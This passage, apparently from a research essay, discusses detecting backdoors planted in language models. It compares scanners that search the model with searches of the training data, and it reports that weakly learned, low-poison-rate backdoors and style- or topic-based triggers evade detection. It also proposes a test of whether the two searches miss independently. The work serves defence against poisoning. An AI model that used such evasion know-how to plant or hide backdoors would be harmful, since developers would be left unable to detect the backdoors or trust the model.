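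But the searches share some weaknesses. If the trigger is a writing style or a topic of conversation, there is no fixed string for a text search or a token look-up to find. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which works from the model alone, would probably also do worse when there are few poisoned examples. A model search that takes its candidate triggers from suspicious documents is not independent of the data search.

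Backdoors that a model has learned only weakly may be hard to find both by testing the model and by searching its training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three model detectors on text classifiers. The standard backdoors used a poison rate of 3%, while a gentler version used 0.5% and half the learning rate. In both versions, training stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. The gentler backdoors were harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, the model's error on the attacker's label with the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 for the standard version, so a detector that searches for low error could have found the trigger and still dismissed it. Spectral signatures, which search the training data, also tended to miss more poisoned images when the model had learned the backdoor less well.

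Researchers could test whether the two searches miss independently by running both on the same planted backdoors and counting how often both miss. If each misses 50 out of 100, independent searches would both miss about 25. If they both miss 45, two empty results leave a 4.8% chance that a backdoor is present, hardly lower than after one. The *ToxScreen* models would suit this test because their training sets come mostly from public collections that researchers could rebuild and search. But their poison rates are 1% or more, so the result would not establish whether the searches miss independently when only 250 documents among 100 million are poisoned.
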